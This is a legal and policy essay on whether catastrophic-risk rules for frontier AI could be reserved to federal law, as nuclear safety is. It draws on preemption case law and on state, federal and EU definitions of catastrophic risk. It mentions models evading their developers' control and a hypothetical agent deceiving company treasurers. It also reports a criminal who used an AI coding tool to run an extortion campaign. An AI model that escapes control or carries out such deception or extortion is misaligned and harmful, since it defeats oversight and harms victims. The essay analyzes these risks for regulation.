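# Can catastrophic-risk safety be separated from other regulation of general-purpose AI?

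## Federal preemption and the nuclear safety line

General-purpose AI models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The same model can draft a contract, write software, tutor a child in algebra and explain a chemistry paper, and the harms that worry lawmakers are about as varied. Some are familiar, like fraud, unsafe products or discrimination in hiring. Others would be disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make law about these harms, and since 2025 lawmakers have been arguing over which of them should.

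Nuclear power law offers a model for separating safety from other regulation. The federal government regulates radiation safety at nuclear plants, while states keep authority over whether a plant is needed, electricity rates and land use. A similar division for AI would make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of mass casualties or very large property loss) and leave fraud, consumer protection, labor law and other matters to the states. It would work only if legislators and judges could distinguish regulation of catastrophic risk from other regulation.

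The argument centers on the largest models, called frontier models. State laws and federal bills define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) note that research and data centers cost a great deal up front, each additional customer costs little, and customers across the country get more or less the same product. They therefore think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of these models and for their extreme risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. They expect states to do better at regulating uses of AI in local markets like housing and insurance.

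Three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AISMA, concern transparency, safety frameworks (developers' written plans for handling severe risks) and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI, so any discussion of an exclusive federal domain in AI concerns how courts would treat a law that Congress has yet to enact.

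### Three ways to displace a state law

Article VI of the U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress chooses how much state law to displace, so a judge in a preemption case mostly tries to work out what Congress meant. The U.S. Supreme Court sorted preemption into three kinds in *English v. General Electric* (1990), a nuclear worker's lawsuit.

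In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it is displacing. Fu and Phillips-Robins give the example of airline deregulation in 1978, when Congress also barred the states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services". That wording would preempt a state law capping fares out of the state's own airports. The Supreme Court has called the judge's task in such cases an easy one. That is a little optimistic, since judges must still decide what counts as a service, but they do have a text to interpret.

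Conflict preemption does not require such a clause. Suppose a federal order forbids growers to sell avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and a state bans those with less than 8 percent. No grower can obey both, so the federal order preempts the state rule. A state law is also preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could obey both governments.

Field preemption is the broadest form of preemption. It displaces a state law because of the law's subject, even if the law doesn't conflict with any federal rule. A court may infer that Congress reserved a subject for federal regulation when that regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state additions, or when the federal interest is dominant. Minnesota, for example, tried to regulate the radioactive waste that nuclear plants discharge. A federal appeals court struck down the rules in 1971, and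 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the next year. In the leading case on the subject, *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983), the Supreme Court placed Minnesota's rules squarely within the reserved field. They were preempted even though a plant could have satisfied both governments by meeting the stricter discharge limit.

Field preemption can be understood as a kind of conflict preemption, as the Court noted in a footnote to *English*, because the state law conflicts with Congress's decision to keep the states out. But the parties argue about different things. In an ordinary conflict case the judge compares two rules, whereas in a field case the judge must determine where the field ends before considering any particular clash. *Holtec International v. The State of New York* (Karas, 2025), the most recent of the nuclear rulings discussed here, starts by identifying the field,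 citing a 2020 Supreme Court decision for that step.

That first step matters a great deal because the test inside the field is so strict. Once Congress has occupied a subject completely, the judge asks only whether the federal statute regulates "in any way" the matter on which the state wants to act. If it does, the state's rule is preempted, even if it is cheap to follow and entirely compatible with the federal one.

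An unclear line between safety and other regulation also causes harm long before a court rules on it. The utilities that sued California in *Pacific Gas* faced 12 to 14 years of planning for a new reactor, and one had spent at least $10 million before even filing a notice of intention to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide their main claim early, partly because it thought it unfair to make an industry spend that much without knowing whether the state's law was valid. Legislatures face similar uncertainty about which of their statutes will survive a preemption challenge.

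Leaving the boundaries of a federal AI field vague would also disadvantage the federal government, because judges would begin with a presumption in favor of state law. When a supposed field includes subjects that states have traditionally governed, courts look for a "clear and manifest" intention to displace state law. Tort and criminal law are such subjects, and they cover much of the everyday trouble AI causes.

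Congress could try to avoid this problem by preempting a very broad field, and it considered something similar in 2025. Section 43201(c) of the original One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, without distinguishing catastrophic risks from other harms. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the provision would have shut out the states without putting federal oversight in their place, and doubts that calling it field preemption would have cured its constitutional problems. The lack of federal oversight is also a legal problem on Fu and Phillips-Robins's account of the case law, under which Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the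 private actors in it. Preempting the field of AI would therefore require federal rules for AI companies, and someone would have to decide what those rules cover.

### From federal monopoly to divided authority

At first there was no line between federal and state authority over nuclear technology, because there was no private nuclear industry for states to regulate. Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first reactor in 1942. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress authorized civilian uses of atomic power and created the Atomic Energy Commission, but the use, control and ownership of the technology remained a federal monopoly until 1954.

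In 1954 Congress reversed its policy and decided that private companies should develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, under federal license and supervision. It gave the Commission exclusive power to license the transfer, possession and use of nuclear materials, leaving the states no role in those matters. But nuclear plants also generate electricity, and states had been regulating electric utilities for decades. Many had utility commissions by 1920. States decided whether a region needed another plant and what a utility could charge for its output. Section 271 of the 1954 Act preserved the authority of federal, state and local agencies over the generation, sale and transmission of electricity from licensed nuclear facilities.

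On the House floor, Representative Yates asked whether the bill would require the Commission to decide if the public needed a plant before licensing it. Representative Cole replied that existing federal and state authorities regulated that question, and added, "We do not touch that in any respect." The Commission regulated safety and security. Like its successor today, it did not assess whether a reactor made economic sense.

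Congress returned to the division in 1959, in amendments meant to clarify who was responsible for what and, on the whole, to give the states more to do. Section 274 let the Commission sign agreements with state governors and hand over regulation of some nuclear materials, in quantities too small to form a critical mass, provided that the state's program was compatible with the federal one. Some activities the Commission had to keep. The list in its present form covers:

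- the construction and operation of reactors and similar facilities, and of uranium enrichment plants;
- the import and export of nuclear materials and facilities;
- the disposal of nuclear waste at sea;
- the disposal of other nuclear material that the regulator considers too hazardous for anyone to dispose of without a license.

The reason was expertise, since the Commission had told Congress that the technical safety questions were so complex that no state was likely to be ready for them in the foreseeable future. Section 274 also contains a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. This clause, section 274(k), preserves state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

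The list and the savings clause divide authority by different criteria. The list reserves certain activities, such as building a reactor, to the federal government regardless of purpose. The savings clause lets a state regulate for purposes other than radiation safety. Congress did not directly say whether a state may regulate a listed activity for one of those other purposes, and much of the later litigation arose from that omission.

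In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and transferred its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which still does it. Congress later gave the states some authority over nuclear safety. In 1977 it let them regulate radioactive air pollutants from nuclear plants, and a few years later it authorized certain state siting and land-use requirements.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 1983

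A 1976 California law barred the state's energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until it found that a demonstrated technology existed for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the federal government had approved it. No such technology existed. Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium. They won at trial but lost on appeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court sided with California. According to the summary of Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), the decision surprised many observers because the justices had deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in two other nuclear cases that term.

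Nuclear waste was hard to place on one side of the line because it raises both safety and economic problems. Badly stored waste can leak and harm people. Waste with nowhere to go also fills up a plant's storage, and the plant may then have to shut down, which makes its electricity expensive and unreliable even if nothing ever leaks.

The U.S. Supreme Court read the history of nuclear regulation from 1954 onward as a system of dual regulation. The federal government controls the radiological safety of building and running a nuclear plant. The states keep their traditional authority over the need for more generating capacity, the type of plant, land use, rates, and similar matters. The Court then set limits on both sides of that division.

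California could not regulate how a company builds or operates a reactor, even for reasons unrelated to safety, because the NRC has exclusive authority over both. The Court also held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from the limited powers that Congress had expressly ceded. A state therefore could not ban new reactors because it thought them unsafe, or even, as California had argued, refuse new construction until the federal government satisfied its safety concerns. But a state could stop new construction on economic grounds, and the Court accepted that California had done so. A committee of the state assembly had described the waste problem as largely economic, and the statute left it to federal officials to judge whether a disposal method was safe, while California required only that one exist.

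Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that California's voters rejected in 1976, would have barred new reactors until someone developed a permanent method of waste disposal, as did the statute the Court upheld. But the initiative's stated reason was the threat of harm to the land and people of California. For that reason, federal law would very probably have preempted it under the Court's reasoning, even though it would have stopped the same reactors.

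So the nuclear line divided the grounds on which the federal and state governments could act, and it gave the federal government direct control over how a plant runs. A state could still keep out every new reactor. The justices acknowledged that a state's authority over the need for electricity was easily enough for it to halt construction by refusing permits one at a time. The line was therefore more modest than people tend to think when they say that nuclear safety is federal.

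### Where the line leaked

The first exception to federal control of nuclear safety came within a year, in a case about the contamination of Karen Silkwood. She was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium contamination on her body and then in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident that month, and her father sued under Oklahoma's ordinary personal injury law. A jury awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Kerr-McGee pointed out that a large penalty for lax safety works much like a safety regulation, and that states may not regulate nuclear safety. It could also show that the federal investigation had found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

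*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) held, by five votes to four, that federal law did not preempt the punitive damages. Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and when it capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident in 1957, it assumed that victims would keep suing under state law. The majority conceded the "tension" between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages for unsafe conduct, but concluded that Congress had meant to tolerate it. That tension matters to anyone who wants to copy the model, because a state jury can punish a plant for handling plutonium carelessly, possibly even if the plant followed the federal rules, although the state legislature cannot regulate how carefully the plant handles it.

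*English v. General Electric* (1990) concerned where the line fell in an employment dispute. Vera English, a technician at a nuclear fuel facility in North Carolina, complained that her coworkers were leaving radioactive spills uncleaned. When nobody acted, she marked the contaminated spots on a work table with red tape and left them for her supervisor to see. General Electric disciplined her and later ended her employment, and she sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The company argued that retaliation against nuclear whistleblowers fell entirely within the federal field, while English argued that the field included only state laws with a safety motive.

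The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both the company's theory and English's. It observed that the company's theory would prevent a state from prosecuting an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower at work. English's would let a state rewrite reactor operations as long as it had a reason other than safety. Under the Court's test, a state law enters the preempted federal field if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators of nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels. Minimum wage and child labor laws fall outside that field, although they affect a plant's budget and so, remotely, its safety. English's claim also fell outside it. The Court accepted that such lawsuits might lead employers to change their safety policies, but found this effect too indirect for preemption.

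That test made the boundary a matter of degree, and lower courts have since used it against laws that look nothing like nuclear regulation. Karas collects several examples. In a 2016 Minnesota case, a worker sued a nuclear plant under the state's disability discrimination law, alleging that the plant had treated him as an alcoholic. Federal rules required the plant to give unescorted access only to people it could reasonably regard as trustworthy and free of substance abuse, and the court held the state claim preempted. In another case, a glider pilot whom police arrested after he flew near a reactor could not sue the operator for carelessly reporting him. Both plaintiffs relied on generally applicable law, which does not single out an industry. Such a law may interfere with federal regulation in only a few of its many applications, and it is hard to see how anyone could list those few in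 advance.

The Supreme Court returned to sorting by activity in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia bans uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a deposit there argued that the ban was really about radiation, since the dangerous steps come later, when the ore is milled and the tailings are stored. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* records that the Court upheld the ban six to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, found that the NRC's authority begins "at the mill, rather than at the mine" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*). Justice Ginsburg, writing for another three, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that a state may regulate an upstream activity within its authority even if the federal government controls what happens downstream.

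This rule is clear, but it lets a state prevent some federally regulated activities without regulating them directly. Virginia's ban on uranium mining makes milling and tailings in the state very unlikely. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, Chief Justice Roberts complained in dissent that the lead opinion had avoided the real issue, which was whether a state may regulate an activity under its own authority as a pretext for regulating one under federal authority.

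The latest case, over the Indian Point nuclear station on the Hudson River north of New York City, tests nearly all of these criteria. The station closed its last reactor in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling it, must dispose of more than a million gallons of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that no practical treatment can remove. The plant released such water into the river throughout its working life, under its federal licenses, and the estimated radiation dose from its liquid discharges is about a thousandth of the 25-millirem safety limit. In August 2023 New York made it unlawful to discharge any radiological substance into the Hudson while decommissioning a nuclear plant. The legislature wrote the law with *Pacific Gas* in mind. The statute's findings concern real estate values and economic development, not health, and the ban applies only "to the extent not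 subject to preemption by federal law".

Holtec sued, and in September 2025 Karas, a federal district judge, ruled for the company. He first found that New York had regulated an activity under federal authority. The federal power over disposal at sea did not apply because the Hudson is an estuary, but the power over licensed disposal did. He then considered the law's purpose. Its sponsors had said repeatedly that the bill was about the local economy, while admitting that the economic harm would come from the public's fear of radiation. Karas called it "a close call" and accepted the economic purpose, but he ruled against New York because of the law's effect. The ban prohibited a disposal method that federal regulators accept, so Holtec had to find another one, check it against NRC rules and carry it out. New York argued that every alternative was also safe. Karas considered this irrelevant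 because the test is whether a state law affects *decisions* about radiological safety, which it can do without making anyone less safe.

If that reading holds, a state law that regulates disposal is preempted even if its motive is truly economic. The reading may not hold, because New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). The appeals court must decide whether the Atomic Energy Act preempts a ban on disposal even when the disposal conforms to an NRC license (Averbach 2026, *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*). In late June 2026 the judges had yet to hear oral argument (Engineering News-Record, *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). Massachusetts officials have so far blocked Holtec from making a similar release at Pilgrim, another closed plant, and the plant's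 owner lost an appeal over it in September 2026 (Barnes 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*).

Radiological safety is comparatively easy to define. It concerns one physical hazard, which engineers can measure in millirem, and a short list of activities that Congress wrote down. If Congress enacted an AI statute on the same pattern, the federal field would be the safety of frontier models against catastrophic risk, and a savings clause would preserve state regulation for every other purpose. A developer would eventually argue in court that a state fraud or child-safety law had forced it to change the safeguards on a frontier model. The judge would have to decide whether that law had a direct and substantial effect on decisions about catastrophic risk, and would need to know what counts as such a decision. Could "catastrophic-risk safety" give that judge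 as usable a boundary as "radiological safety", though imperfect, has given judges in nuclear cases?

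## What AI statutes mean by catastrophic risk

Three state laws and two House bills define "catastrophic risk", mostly in the same words. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed AISMA in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the GAAIA discussion draft in June 2026. They followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

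### The elements of the definition

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

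- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable" excludes harms that result from highly unusual chains of events, and "material" excludes remote chances, but none of the five definitions specifies how likely a harm must be. Courts have interpreted "material" for decades in securities law, where it means roughly that a reasonable investor would care, but they have no comparable body of cases on AI.

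The material contribution requirement excludes harms in which the model played little or no part. If a bomber asks a chatbot to translate a train timetable, the bombing doesn't depend on the chatbot in any serious way. The contribution must come from the developer's conduct, which includes storing the model. A developer may therefore create a catastrophic risk without releasing anything, if it guards a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so poorly that thieves can take them.

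The numerical threshold excludes most of the harms that ordinary courts handle, such as a defective product, a biased rejection letter or a scam on one retiree. The texts require *more than* 50 victims, although the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, gives the figure as "50+". Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. The definitions don't explain what makes an injury serious.

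These numbers have changed over time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that state bills used a threshold of 100 deaths until the final text of SB 53 lowered it to 50. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the property figure at $500 million and also covered other grave harms to public safety. The figures look like the result of bargaining, since it is hard to see any natural break between 50 victims and 51.

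The single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up slowly. A hiring tool could treat thousands of applicants unfairly, one at a time, without any event that a lawyer could call an incident. But the statutes don't define "incident", and the three state laws, unlike the FRONTIER Act, have no comma before "arising from a single incident". A lawyer could therefore argue that in the state laws the phrase qualifies only the property loss. Any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed would then count, regardless of what the model had done. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make the three routes nearly pointless for deaths.

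The required routes to harm exclude more cases than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a frontier model that sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals makes an error and overdoses 60 patients. The model caused the harm in a single incident, with enough victims to meet the thresholds. But it did not escape anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon, and a mistaken overdose isn't murder or assault, because both crimes require a guilty state of mind. The incident would therefore fall outside all five definitions, and the ordinary law of medical negligence and product liability would apply.

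The same list also includes ordinary crimes that state prosecutors have long handled, such as extortion and theft by false pretense, a form of fraud in which someone gets people to hand over property by lying to them. Under SB 53, fraud becomes a catastrophic risk only when it is large enough, occurs in a single incident and has no human supervising it, so large-scale fraud is a good test of the line between catastrophic risk and ordinary crime. The list also makes intent hard to judge. To decide whether a model's conduct "would be" murder in a human, a judge has to imagine a human doing the same thing and decide what that person would have been thinking, and the statutes contain no method for doing so.

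### What the exclusions remove

SB 53 excludes a risk from information a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. The word "form" is harder to apply. For example, a model might assemble all the steps of a dangerous procedure, which are spread across twenty published papers, and correct the user's mistakes along the way. The exclusion would probably not protect the developer here, because the coaching isn't public and the exclusion covers information, while the weapons part of the definition covers assistance.

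SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the U.S. Army lawfully used a frontier model to help kill 60 enemy soldiers, those deaths would not count toward catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state governments or unlawful federal acts. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which mostly repeats the definition's own requirement of a material contribution.

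Lost equity value does not count as property loss. A billion dollars is a modest change in the market value of a large company, so without this rule a fall in share price could cross the threshold even if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The amended text of RAISE, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives the rule its own section. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, placed it among the penalties. The rule excludes only equity. Money in a bank account and stolen trade secrets still count, because the statutes define property as tangible or intangible.

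### How the state laws and federal bills differ

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk identical, and the enacted text of Illinois's AISMA matches them. California's SB 53 also has a second definition, in its whistleblower protections, that refers to foundation models, including those below the computing threshold for frontier models. An employee in California may therefore be protected for reporting a danger that the rest of the statute does not cover.

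The federal texts depart from this wording more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| | SB 53, RAISE and AISMA | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | GAAIA (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Developer's conduct will "materially contribute" | Same | Harm "as a result of" what the model does |
| Threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss | Same | Same |
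| Single incident | Required | Required | Not required |
| Weapons route | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with the same weapons or cyber weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with the same weapons but not cyber weapons |
| Public information | Excluded | Excluded | No separate exclusion |
| Lawful federal activity | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
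| Lost equity value | Excluded | Excluded | No exclusion |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds cyber weapons to the weapons its definition covers. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or escapes someone's control. That would usually exclude an attack by a criminal who directs a model step by step while writing destructive software. The FRONTIER Act would include that attack if it crossed the numerical threshold. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is not publicly available, so even mediocre help can count.

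The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (GAAIA, 2026) is broader than the other texts in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that GAAIA's definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Ten unconnected poisonings that each seriously injured six people could therefore cross the threshold together, if a model had given the necessary help in all ten. Under SB 53, each poisoning would be a separate incident, far below the threshold. GAAIA also has no rule on lost equity, and shares are intangible property, so a fall in the stock market might count.

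GAAIA may be narrower on causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a heroin user's death, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "results from" generally requires that the harm would not have happened otherwise, so a contributing cause is not enough. A judge who read GAAIA's "as a result of" the same way would exclude an attack that the attacker could have carried out without the model, even if the model made it considerably easier.

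Obernolte and Trahan restored the single-incident requirement in the FRONTIER Act, about seven weeks after the date on the GAAIA draft. If Congress let only the federal government regulate catastrophic risk, an edit of a few words like this one would change how much of their own law the states could keep.

### The European Union's systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a much broader term, "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

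A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It singles out four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offense, meaning help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale.

The American definitions do not include manipulation. Developers who sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The incidents they must report can also be much smaller. CSIS lists a single death, serious harm to the environment and violations of fundamental rights among the EU's "serious incidents". The AI Act's strictest duties for models begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and EU officials can apply them to smaller models they consider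 dangerous enough.

The EU's definition can be vague because less depends on it. The AI Act puts the duties of general-purpose model developers in one chapter and the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, in another. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties under the first chapter, and the company and the employers who use its tool have duties under the second. Both sets of duties apply without anyone having to decide whether hiring discrimination is a model risk or a use risk. The line between the chapters does affect who investigates, because the European Commission enforces the model duties and national authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk uses. But both chapters are EU law, and the line between them doesn't determine which government may legislate, as a preemption line would.

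### A pathogen on either side of the threshold

Suppose a man with a little training in biology wants to infect the audience at an indoor concert, and a frontier model helps him make and release a pathogen, correcting errors that no published source covers. The weapons route applies in all five texts because the help is expert-level and not available from public sources.

Suppose 38 people become seriously ill if the hall is well ventilated, and 64 if the ventilation has broken down. The developer trained the same model with the same safeguards in both cases, and the conversation was identical. Because of the ventilation alone, the harm satisfies every element of the definition in the second case but not the first.

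But the definition concerns risk, and the risk existed before the concert. A model that could give this kind of help posed a foreseeable danger to more than 50 people on the day the developer released it, regardless of how the attack turned out. The developer would therefore have the same duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risk in both cases. The 38 illnesses would be good evidence that the danger was real.

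The casualty count matters more for incident reporting. All three state laws require developers to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear whether this covers an attack that could have injured 64 people but injured 38. A strict reader would say it doesn't, since a catastrophic risk is a risk to more than 50 people. Someone reading the phrase more broadly would count the attack because the risk materialized, even though luck kept the injuries below that threshold.

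The strict reading would be awkward because infections take time to appear. There might be 12 patients in the hospital on Monday and 55 by the end of the following week. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. On the strict reading, these reporting periods could not start until the fifty-first serious case, and the developer might be among the last to learn of that case.

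State criminal law would apply to the attacker in either case, and the victims could try to sue. The harder problem would arise if Congress reserved catastrophic-risk safety to the federal government and a state then required developers to block coaching on pathogens. The state could say its rule was aimed at attacks on a dozen people, well below the threshold. But a model refuses to help before anyone knows how many people will fall ill. The same refusal prevents an attack on a dozen people or on 64, so the number of victims cannot separate the state's rule from the federal one.

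### Applying the threshold before anyone is hurt

For casualties, the statutory test is whether there is a "material" probability that an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. This is different from a threshold on expected harm, which is the average number of people killed or seriously injured across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Expected harm and the probability of a catastrophe can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model is certain to contribute to an attack that injures exactly 40 people. Its expected harm is 40 injuries, but the probability of more than 50 victims is zero. Another model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that injures 2,000. Its expected harm is only 20 injuries, yet it poses a catastrophic risk if a court considers 1 percent material. This result is sensible for a law about catastrophes, but it requires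 someone to estimate a small probability from almost no past cases and then decide whether it is large enough to matter legally.

In practice, developers would mostly test for capabilities rather than forecast casualties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. A developer might test whether its model can guide a novice past the hard steps in making a weapon. It can do this before release, without predicting the circumstances of an attack, such as the ventilation in a concert hall.

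Developers choose those thresholds, so two companies could set them at different levels and both comply. That is tolerable in a transparency law, which is meant to make companies explain themselves. But it would be a strange way to define the limits of state power, because a company could influence which state laws applied to it by editing its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but developers would still identify the thresholds.

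Elsewhere, the bill does use something close to expected value. Licensed independent organizations would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Because these assessors would have to weigh benefits, they could not keep economics out of the safety decision, as the NRC can.

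Some provisions rely on observable events rather than forecasts. It is much easier to establish whether a model escaped than to estimate how many people it might have killed. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The state laws count these events only if they cause death or bodily injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, reads the Act's loss-of-control trigger as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

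The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers make the forecast unavoidable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any model that poses a catastrophic risk today, even if the harm is far off. A judge would probably look for signs that the harm was close, although the definition doesn't mention any.

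A judge could decide a weapons case without paying much attention to the 50-person threshold, because a model that can coach someone through a biological attack on 40 people can almost certainly do the same for an attack on 60. Evidence of the capability is nearly enough. Such evidence is less conclusive for theft. Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, can persuade one company's treasurer to send $2 million to a false account. If it does the same to 600 companies, the losses reach $1.2 billion. A test before release could show that the agent can deceive a treasurer, but not whether it would stop at one company or reach all 600, or whether a court would call 600 thefts a single incident.

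## Cyberattacks and fraud as ordinary crimes and as catastrophic risks

Many people make a living from hacking or fraud, while very few ever try to make a pathogen. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore overlaps with ordinary law most in cases of hacking and fraud, and by 2026 there were enough real cases to test the definition.

### One skill, many uses

Some software mistakes let outsiders read or change things that the owner meant to protect. Finding one takes much the same work whoever is looking. An engineer would repair it, but a petty criminal might use it to steal a shop's customer list, and a saboteur could use it against a water utility that runs the same program.

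Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who stole data from companies and extorted them. The attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the same companies for reporting flaws through their official programs, which would mean those companies paid for the same skill the attacker used against them.

Compared with the ability to coach someone through making a pathogen, the ability to find software flaws is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, because most uses of that skill are harmless or merely criminal. What separates a catastrophe from a nuisance is the target and the scale of the damage. (Whether a developer could remove the dangerous part of the skill and keep the rest is a technical question.)

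Capability still matters somewhat, since a model that finds only trivial flaws is unlikely to bring down a well-defended power grid. But capability has become a worse guide to the kind of attack under way. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded team. In the cases they studied, a lone activist, several criminals after money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

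### Extortion with a person in charge

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them (*Threat Intelligence Report*, 2025). The victims included health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies, and the demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025).

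Extortion is on the statutory list of crimes, but the amounts fall far below the $1 billion threshold. If all 17 organizations had paid the highest demand, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the threshold. A lawyer could also treat the extortion of each organization as a separate incident.

SB 53 covers extortion only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, which is harder to judge. A single person ran the operation, but Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Someone who sets the aim of a crime and waits for the money is supervising it in the ordinary sense, even if the software does all the work.

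The human overseer here wanted the harm, whereas most writing on AI safety assumes that an overseer would stop the machine from causing it. SB 53 doesn't require an overseer to be well-meaning, so a criminal's supervision seems to take the crime outside this part of the definition. The FRONTIER Act might cover a much larger version of the same crime through its provision on cyber weapons, although it doesn't define the term.

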